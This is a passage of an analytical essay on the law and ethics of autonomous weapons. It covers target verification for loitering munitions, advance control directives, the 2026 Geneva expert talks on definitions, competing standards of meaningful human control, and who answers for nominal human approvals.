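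Whether 69 per cent is enough depends partly on whose military manual the planners follow. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The large search would pass the Norwegian test but be hard to defend under the French and Spanish one. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do.

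These calculations assume that the software's mistakes are independent. If all 20 vehicles are the same model of trailer under the same tarpaulin, the software may identify all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. A single munition can strike only once, but a swarm of 20 could hit all 20 trailers before anyone noticed the fault. A limit on the number of attacks, such as making the swarm stop after two strikes until someone has inspected the results, would reduce the loss to two trailers.

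Narrowing the target type can help more than shrinking the area. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. A tractor emits no radar signal, so it cannot cause the kind of mistake counted in the table. But the Harpy will also miss any launcher whose crew keeps its radar off.

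These figures do not cover strikes in which the munition identifies its target correctly but the circumstances are wrong. Suppose planners check the road at noon, find no civilians, and launch ten minutes later. At 12:40 a bus breaks down beside a real launcher. The munition correctly matches the launcher, in the permitted area and on its only strike, and kills the passengers. If the chance that civilians will stop there is 3 per cent in any ten minutes, the chance that some will have stopped is 6 per cent after 20 minutes and 17 per cent after an hour. A time limit reduces this risk because the planners must look again, but it cannot remove it.

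The planners could also program the munition to break off its attack if it detects people or another vehicle nearby. That might save the bus passengers, provided the software recognises a bus. It would not help if the crew had surrendered by radio, or if headquarters had called off the operation that made the launcher worth attacking, because neither would be visible to the camera.

### Who verifies a target that nobody has seen

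The same difficulty arises in law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, asks when they can fulfil this duty if the weapon will find its own target after launch.

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target falls into a legal category that permits attack. The attacker also confirms that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those tests, which Sari calls individuation. He shows how people and machines would share these tasks with the Harpy and with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In the bomb's standard use, a person assigns it a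 particular target. Sari imagines a more ambitious use, in which it searches for several types of vehicle and ranks what it finds.

| Task | Harpy | Sari's camera-guided weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Planners supply a library of radar signatures; the weapon searches for emissions | Planners supply target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | Planners set the certainty required; the weapon compares the signal with its library | Planners set the certainty required; the weapon compares the image with features it has learned |
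| Legal category | People decide before launch | People decide before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms the emitter and strikes at once | The weapon confirms one vehicle and must keep track of it until it strikes |

The Harpy does less of the verification than the camera-guided weapon because it detects the feature that makes something a target, an enemy radar's transmissions. The camera-guided weapon relies on features that are only associated with launchers, such as the outline of a vehicle. It would do even more of the verification if it adjusted those features itself, because it would then be helping to change the category of target that people had approved.

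Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty at activation. The duty applies to the particular object under attack, and at activation the planners know only the category of target. They can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the next vehicle on the road is a launcher or a lorry.

The ICRC, by contrast, places the human decision at the moment of activation. It argues that machines can perform technical tasks but that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon selects its targets without people, they have to assess beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and period. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, area and duration to make that assessment realistic.

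Sari replies that this position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because people would have to make every legal determination themselves and cannot make one of them before launch. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, and most states do not state it either. He would let machines carry out part of the verification, while the people who plan and decide on the attack remain bound by the duty to verify.

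He seems right that a planner who has approved a category of target has not yet verified any particular vehicle. The ICRC has a partial answer, because the treaty requires planners only to do what is "feasible". Planners who choose a small area, a distinctive target and a short search may have met that requirement. This holds only if nothing more is feasible. If the munition has a camera and a working link, someone could still look at the target before it strikes. A force shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by buying weapons without links, but it has some reason to try if the standard depends on the equipment available.

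Sari thinks the duty to assess proportionality also arises only after the weapon has chosen a target, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. He sees three ways to meet this duty. The weapon can send its data to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack. Software can make the assessment, though he considers this beyond current systems. Or the weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that no weighing is needed. The last option is the easiest to build, but a munition that avoided every farm building, fence and parked car could rarely attack except in empty terrain such as desert.

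A fixed limit on expected deaths, like the 0.2 that the planners set in the farmhouse example, falls between the second and third of these. People do the weighing in advance, and software applies the result. On Sari's account, they have prepared for the assessment but not finished it, because they don't yet know the value of the actual launcher or how many people are beside it.

### Advance control directives

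Devitt proposes recording such decisions in an advance control directive, similar to the advance care directive in medicine, which lets people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In the control directive, a commander and expert advisers could set out what an autonomous weapon may do in situations that will move too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow.

Preparing the people who sign a directive matters more than the document itself. Devitt wants them to have worked with the weapon in development, simulation, exercises and trials, and in the theatre of war. They would slow down simulations of fast systems to examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow systems to cover weeks of patrol in an afternoon. By the end, they should have good reason to be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets, and should know who will be accountable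 for its use.

A directive for the loitering munition might allow one strike on an air-defence vehicle with its radar transmitting, in a named area of 4 square kilometres, within 20 minutes of the last check for civilians. It might require the munition to break off if it detects people or another vehicle within 60 metres, or if it loses its link. An officer would sign the directive, and only a named superior could extend the time limit. If the munition then hit a bus, investigators could establish whether it had operated outside the directive's terms or whether those terms were flawed.

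The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients give directives about their own bodies, while a commander gives them about other people's lives. And when a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, a doctor at the bedside can interpret it. The munition has nobody to do that, so its directive needs a rule for unforeseen cases. The safest rule is not to attack, although a ship under missile attack might need to fire by default.

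Devitt does not claim to settle what a directive must contain or whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for one to work. A contract cannot fully explain behaviour that the people who wrote it never anticipated. Trials can reduce this problem, but the enemy will look for situations that the trials did not cover.

### The Geneva dispute over the moment of engagement

The government experts in Geneva in September 2026 also disagreed about how much people must decide in advance. Their draft did not define a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. This excluded ordinary guided missiles. On 31 August the chair proposed excluding a weapon only if those people had also determined "the moment of engagement".

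Suppose an officer picks one launcher at ten in the morning and sends a munition to strike it when it leaves cover. The launcher leaves cover at four in the afternoon, next to a school. The officer chose the target but not the time or surroundings of the strike. His munition would have been an autonomous weapon under the chair's proposal but not under the earlier draft.

The debate appears in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript without official status. Israel wanted to delete the addition, arguing that a person who has determined the target has already made the critical judgement. China objected that the new words would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. It noted that armies have used weapons set off by their targets since the First World War, and that the operators cannot know in advance when this will happen.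 Belgium feared the opposite, that autonomous weapons would fall outside the definition once somebody had fixed their targets and circumstances beforehand. Israel and China seem to have read the effect correctly, since an extra condition makes an exclusion harder to meet.

Other states looked for a looser phrase. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada, South Africa and Denmark supported. The United States proposed "timing of attack", which Japan preferred because a precise moment might be technically impossible to determine. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine circumstances such as a change in the weather or an enemy's reaction. It suggested that people determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea agreed.

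Singapore's wording fits the bus example best. The planners could not have determined that a bus would break down, but they could have anticipated that vehicles use the road and asked what the munition would do if one stopped. The wording is weak, however, in that an officer can easily claim to have taken something into account.

The central definition in the experts' report, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without a human operator intervening. On 4 September, hours before the experts adopted the report, the chair recorded how they understood the definition. According to the UN transcript, a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. He did not mention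 the timing or circumstances of engagement. A UN (2026) transcript from the following week confirms that the experts adopted the report by consensus.

On the chair's reading, the loitering munition that attacks without approval is an autonomous weapon even if it searches only 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, because the planners chose a category of target and the software selects the vehicle. If an operator picks out one launcher on live video and the munition only steers itself there, he has determined the specific target, as the operators of lock-on drones in Ukraine usually do. His duties under the law of war are the same whether or not the munition counts as autonomous. If a bus stops beside the launcher and the expected harm to its passengers becomes excessive, he has to call off the strike if he still can.

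## Whether authorisation counts as meaningful human control

Diplomats can agree on which weapons are autonomous and still disagree about how much a person must know and do for an attack to be under human control. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have proposed several standards, and the same approval step can meet some of them and fail others. Two versions of the loitering munition illustrate the differences.

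In both the *quick check* and the *full review*, the munition attacks only if the operator approves. In the quick check, he sees the label "air-defence vehicle", the score of 0.87 and a position on a map, and he has 20 seconds to decide before the nomination lapses. In the full review, he has ten minutes and live video, and he hears from a soldier who has looked at the vehicle without knowing what the software reported. He can refuse without harming his career, and he can abort the munition's dive.

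### Applying the standards

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, did most to bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its original 2013 version had three elements. *Information* means the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects there, and know why this particular object has come up as a target. *Action* means a person must take an active step to start the attack. *Accountability* means the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

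The quick check meets the action element but clearly fails on information. The full review does much better, but live video and a soldier's report do not show why the software proposed this launcher and held back another. The planners would have to add the rule the software uses to rank targets. Neither version ensures accountability by itself, since that depends on whether anyone investigates afterwards.

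Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who doubts that a robot could be ethical in the way a person is, sorts human control of weapons into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
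5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey accepts level 1 if the person is fully aware of the situation around the target, thinks actively about the attack, has time to consider what the target is and who else might be hurt, and can call the attack off quickly. He accepts level 2 only if the person really deliberates and is free to reject every target on the list. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias.

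Both versions of the munition are at level 3, so both fail Sharkey's standard. That seems too strict for the version with full review, which meets nearly all of his conditions for level 1. His objection to level 3 is based on how people behave, which can be tested by planting errors. If reviewers at a post caught almost as many wrong targets as people who searched for targets themselves, the objection would be much weaker for that post, although it would still be at level 3.

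In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

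Tracking is easiest to judge by changing one fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the launcher's crew surrenders during the quick check, the label, the score and the map stay the same, so the operator still approves the attack. The munition and its operator together therefore fail to track a fact that should have stopped the attack. In the full review, the soldier can report the surrender and the operator can refuse.

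Testers could measure how much a report of surrender affects reviewers' decisions. Suppose they give reviewers at a post 50 target nominations, and some weeks later the same 50, each with a report that the crew has surrendered. A fall in approvals from 46 to 2 would show that surrender affects the reviewers' decisions, while a fall from 46 to 45 would show that it hardly does.

Tracing gives a less obvious result, because the person who understands the system need not be the operator. A planner who knew how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers, and accepted responsibility for using it anyway, might satisfy the condition even if the operator made only the quick check. An operator who had not been taught the software's typical mistakes would not satisfy it himself, even in the full review, however much time he had.

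The ICRC directs its proposals at autonomous weapons, so they may not apply to a munition that waits for approval. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of the risk with other objects, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. This limit would allow an air-defence launcher as a target, but not a farm lorry that an army had borrowed to move ammunition.

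In both versions, the law of war requires the operator to do everything feasible to verify the target. If a launcher is likely to stay where it is for an hour, an operator who looks at a label for 20 seconds has probably not done so. The full review would usually satisfy the duty.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for that judgement or list what an operator must know. US diplomats said in Geneva in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

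In a statement at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States did not mention any revision of this rule, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is weak evidence that the rule is unchanged, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to announce a revision at such a meeting.

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", even if software finds, ranks and presents those targets. Both versions would probably fall into this class, so they would avoid the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before use. The directive still requires operators to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, and designers to provide controls that trained operators can readily understand. But a commander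 who considered 20 seconds enough for appropriate care could defend the quick check.

| Standard | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's elements | Fails on information, passes on action; accountability doubtful | Passes if the operator also learns why the software proposed this vehicle and somebody investigates mistakes |
| Sharkey's levels | Fails | Fails, though it meets most of the conditions for level 1 |
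| Tracking and tracing | Fails tracking; may pass tracing because of a planner | Passes tracking for facts that reach the operator; tracing depends on training or on a planner |
| ICRC position | Probably outside its proposed rules; probably falls short of the legal duty to verify | Probably outside its proposed rules; usually meets the duty to verify |
| Directive 3000.09 | May pass, depending on what commanders consider appropriate | Passes if the weapon also meets the rules on testing and design |

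### Why the verdicts differ

The full review fails only Sharkey's test, because only he grades an arrangement by who picks the target first. Article 36's test depends on what the person knows when acting. An arrangement could therefore satisfy Article 36 and still be at Sharkey's level 3, while an operator who chose hastily from a long list would be at level 2 with very little information.

A deeper disagreement is whether people must control each attack or may control a weapon's behaviour over a period. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give approval no special status. A munition that attacked without approval, but held off whenever a careful and well-informed commander would have, could meet both of their conditions. Article 36 would ask whether switching the munition on in the morning counted as the positive action that started an attack that afternoon. The Pentagon's rule allows either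 kind of control.

Tracking seems the most useful of these standards for judging an approval step, because it explains what is wrong with the quick check and a post can test for it. Its weakness is that a system that reliably carried out the orders of a commander who wanted to terrorise a village would respond very well to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by counting only the relevant moral reasons, but somebody must then decide which reasons those are, and the law of war is the obvious place to start. An army that used tracking as its standard would therefore still need the legal duties alongside it.

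The Pentagon's rule is the easiest to satisfy. Its defenders can fairly reply that a ship under missile attack and a munition circling over farmland need different amounts of human involvement, so any fixed minimum would be wrong for one of them. This difference justifies setting different minimums for different uses, but it does not justify having no minimum for the munition.

### What the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026

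The government experts remained sharply divided after their March session, with several states still pressing for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They still adopted a final report in September. The chair dates the adoption to the 4th and Human Rights Watch to the early hours of the 5th, probably because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" on the evening of the 4th.

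The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The chair said it also specifies how people exercise both and lists measures to support them, along with measures on accountability and on reducing risk over a weapon's whole life. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". No delegate who described the report mentioned a duty to approve each attack.

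Measures in earlier drafts suggest what the experts had in mind. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, asked states to operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. It also asked them to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could disable itself. Most of these measures concern planning and supervision. The measure most relevant to approval asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but did not specify how.

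Several provisions did not survive, or survived in a weaker form:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted report, according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | December 2025: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed to comply with international law | "Control and human judgment" needed to comply with the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | December 2025: states should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
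| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | December 2025: use prohibited | Brazil regrets that the report does not recognise this prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July 2026: required | References removed |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission parameters | December 2025: no significant change without human intervention | France lists limits on such changes among the missing elements |
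| Manufacture, acquisition and transfer | December 2025: states to refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |

Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained more mildly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the UN transcript of 3 September, the chair said the paragraph on manufacture was dropped because some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties.

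The softening had begun much earlier. Digital Watch notes that a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later the draft only described such judgement and control as "needed". The December 2025 draft does not contain the word "meaningful". The programme for the September session (UNODA 2026) lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

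The placement of "human" may matter too. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The US and Brazilian delegates later described the adopted text as dealing with "control and human judgment". That phrasing leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Human Rights Watch, however, reported that the text affirms "human control and judgment".

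The most serious loss for an approving operator is probably the references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, because the operator needs error rates to know when to distrust a label. The ICRC's comments confirm that the July draft used the words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability". The December draft used none of these three words, so Brazil's delegate overstated the case by saying that all earlier versions had called for them.

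Part of the idea remains, since according to the chair the report requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. He had changed the requirement to this wording on 3 September because an understanding "is difficult to ensure". An army could meet the new wording with a clear test report, even if the operator had never read it.

### A weapon that waits for approval may escape the rules

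These measures apply only to lethal autonomous weapons, which are defined as doing their tasks without a human operator intervening. Approval seems to count as intervening. If so, the munition that waits for approval falls outside the definition, and these rules don't require anyone to show that its operator had the time or information to refuse. A government could therefore exempt the munition from the rules by adding the quick check.

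In September 2025, the draft definition of autonomous weapons covered those that "select and engage", and states disputed whether to add "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes. Each task added to the definition narrows it, because a weapon falls outside it if a person does any one of the tasks. In December, the chair restored "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he also responded to the worry about narrowing by adding a sentence that says a weapon remains within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

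The chair's explanation before the report's adoption closes part of the gap. The UN transcript shows him saying that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. If a technician can switch off a munition's "approval required" setting, the munition is capable of attacking without approval. On the chair's reading, it probably counts as an autonomous weapon even while the setting is on, whereas a munition that physically cannot dive without the operator's signal does not.

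Many munitions will fall between these cases, because a software update could quickly remove the wait. It is also unclear how much influence the chair's spoken explanation will have. Colombia wants the explanation to be part of the basis for future work, while Türkiye stressed that the definition is descriptive and does not bind future discussions.

The exclusion for targets that people have determined themselves is hard to apply to approvals. An operator who approves a nomination after 20 seconds can claim to have determined that target, although he did nothing to find it and could hardly have rejected it. The UK's data protection regulator has faced this problem in recruitment, where it treats decisions as automated if a manager clicks through them reflexively. Treaty writers could likewise provide that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person had enough information and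 time to refuse.

A munition outside the definition is still subject to the law of war, but not to the additional guidance on how people should meet their legal duties with a machine's help.

### The November mandate and the positions of states

The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the weapons convention in November 2026. Under the resulting two-year mandate, the group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

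Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". The parties decide by consensus, so a majority could not settle the matter.

In September the main positions on human control were already clear. Russia said that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The United States welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgement and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. India wanted deliberation to continue without stigmatising the technology, and China wanted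 a mandate that everyone could accept.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among those that wanted to start negotiating. France was willing to negotiate but ready to accept less. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but warned against adopting them too early, since a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. But waiting for those states lets them decide how quickly rules are adopted, and they have little reason to hurry.

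Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand.

Türkiye is right that control need not be constant or direct. Neither Article 36 nor the ICRC asks an officer to steer a missile, and an officer can control a strike by choosing the target, time and area well. But a government could use Türkiye's position to defend either a carefully tested plan or a quick check, because it doesn't specify how much control is enough. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, answers that question only for the extreme cases. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control,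 and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### Who answers for a nominal approval

Suppose the operator in the quick check puts his name to an attack on what turns out to be a lorry, and the driver dies. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls his position a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people come to blame a human operator for a failure of an automated system over which he had little control. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who built and bought it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

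One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators acted on what they saw and took much of the blame. Similarly, the Patriot officer who readied the launchers in 2003, and whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, used a control that did something he did not expect.

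An approver can still be to blame. An operator who ignores a soldier's report of a family beside the vehicle has done wrong, regardless of the software's output. Even in the quick check, an operator can refuse. If he knows he can't verify the target and approves it anyway, he takes part in a practice he has reason to distrust. How much he is to blame for this depends on the consequences of refusing and on whether anyone had told him how often the labels were wrong.

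Safety investigators use a substitution test, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, to judge whether another competent person with the same training, information and time would probably have made the same mistake. They can use planted errors to estimate how likely that is. If trained reviewers at the post catch 20 in 100 lorries mislabelled as launchers, an operator who missed one made a mistake his colleagues make four times in five. If they catch 95, his mistake needs more explanation. The planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as the real one for the comparison to be fair to him.

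The usual reply to Elish's worry is that responsibility extends beyond the operator. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who limits reviews to 20 seconds, and has seen how few errors his reviewers catch, knows that they are likely to miss many more.

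Command responsibility is hard to apply when an operator honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. The operator has probably not committed one, since the main war crimes of this kind require intent or something close to it. If he hasn't, his commander can't be liable for failing to prevent it.

Prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own conduct. Planners share the duty to take precautions, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones. A commander who kept using a process he knew approved dozens of wrong targets a day might be reckless in this sense. Proving it would be hard, and a commander who had never tested his reviewers could say he did not know. Testing the reviewers regularly and sending the results to him by name would remove that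 excuse.

Command responsibility also does not cover people outside the chain of command, such as the engineer who chose the training images or the official who bought the software. The state can pay compensation for its forces' unlawful acts, and an army can discipline people for carelessness that is not a crime. Neither remedy works well when many people each contributed a little and can blame the others. An approval step is attractive partly because it avoids this problem by always identifying one person who approved the decision.

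An army can also name the officer who decides how long reviewers have, what evidence they see and what happens when they refuse, and require the officer to sign for those decisions. If a lorry driver dies after a quick check, investigators would then start with that officer as well as the operator. The December draft called for individual accountability within a responsible chain of human command, but didn't specify who should answer for a badly designed approval step. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on accountability than the September report contains, and France listed how to put accountability into practice among the matters still to be worked out.
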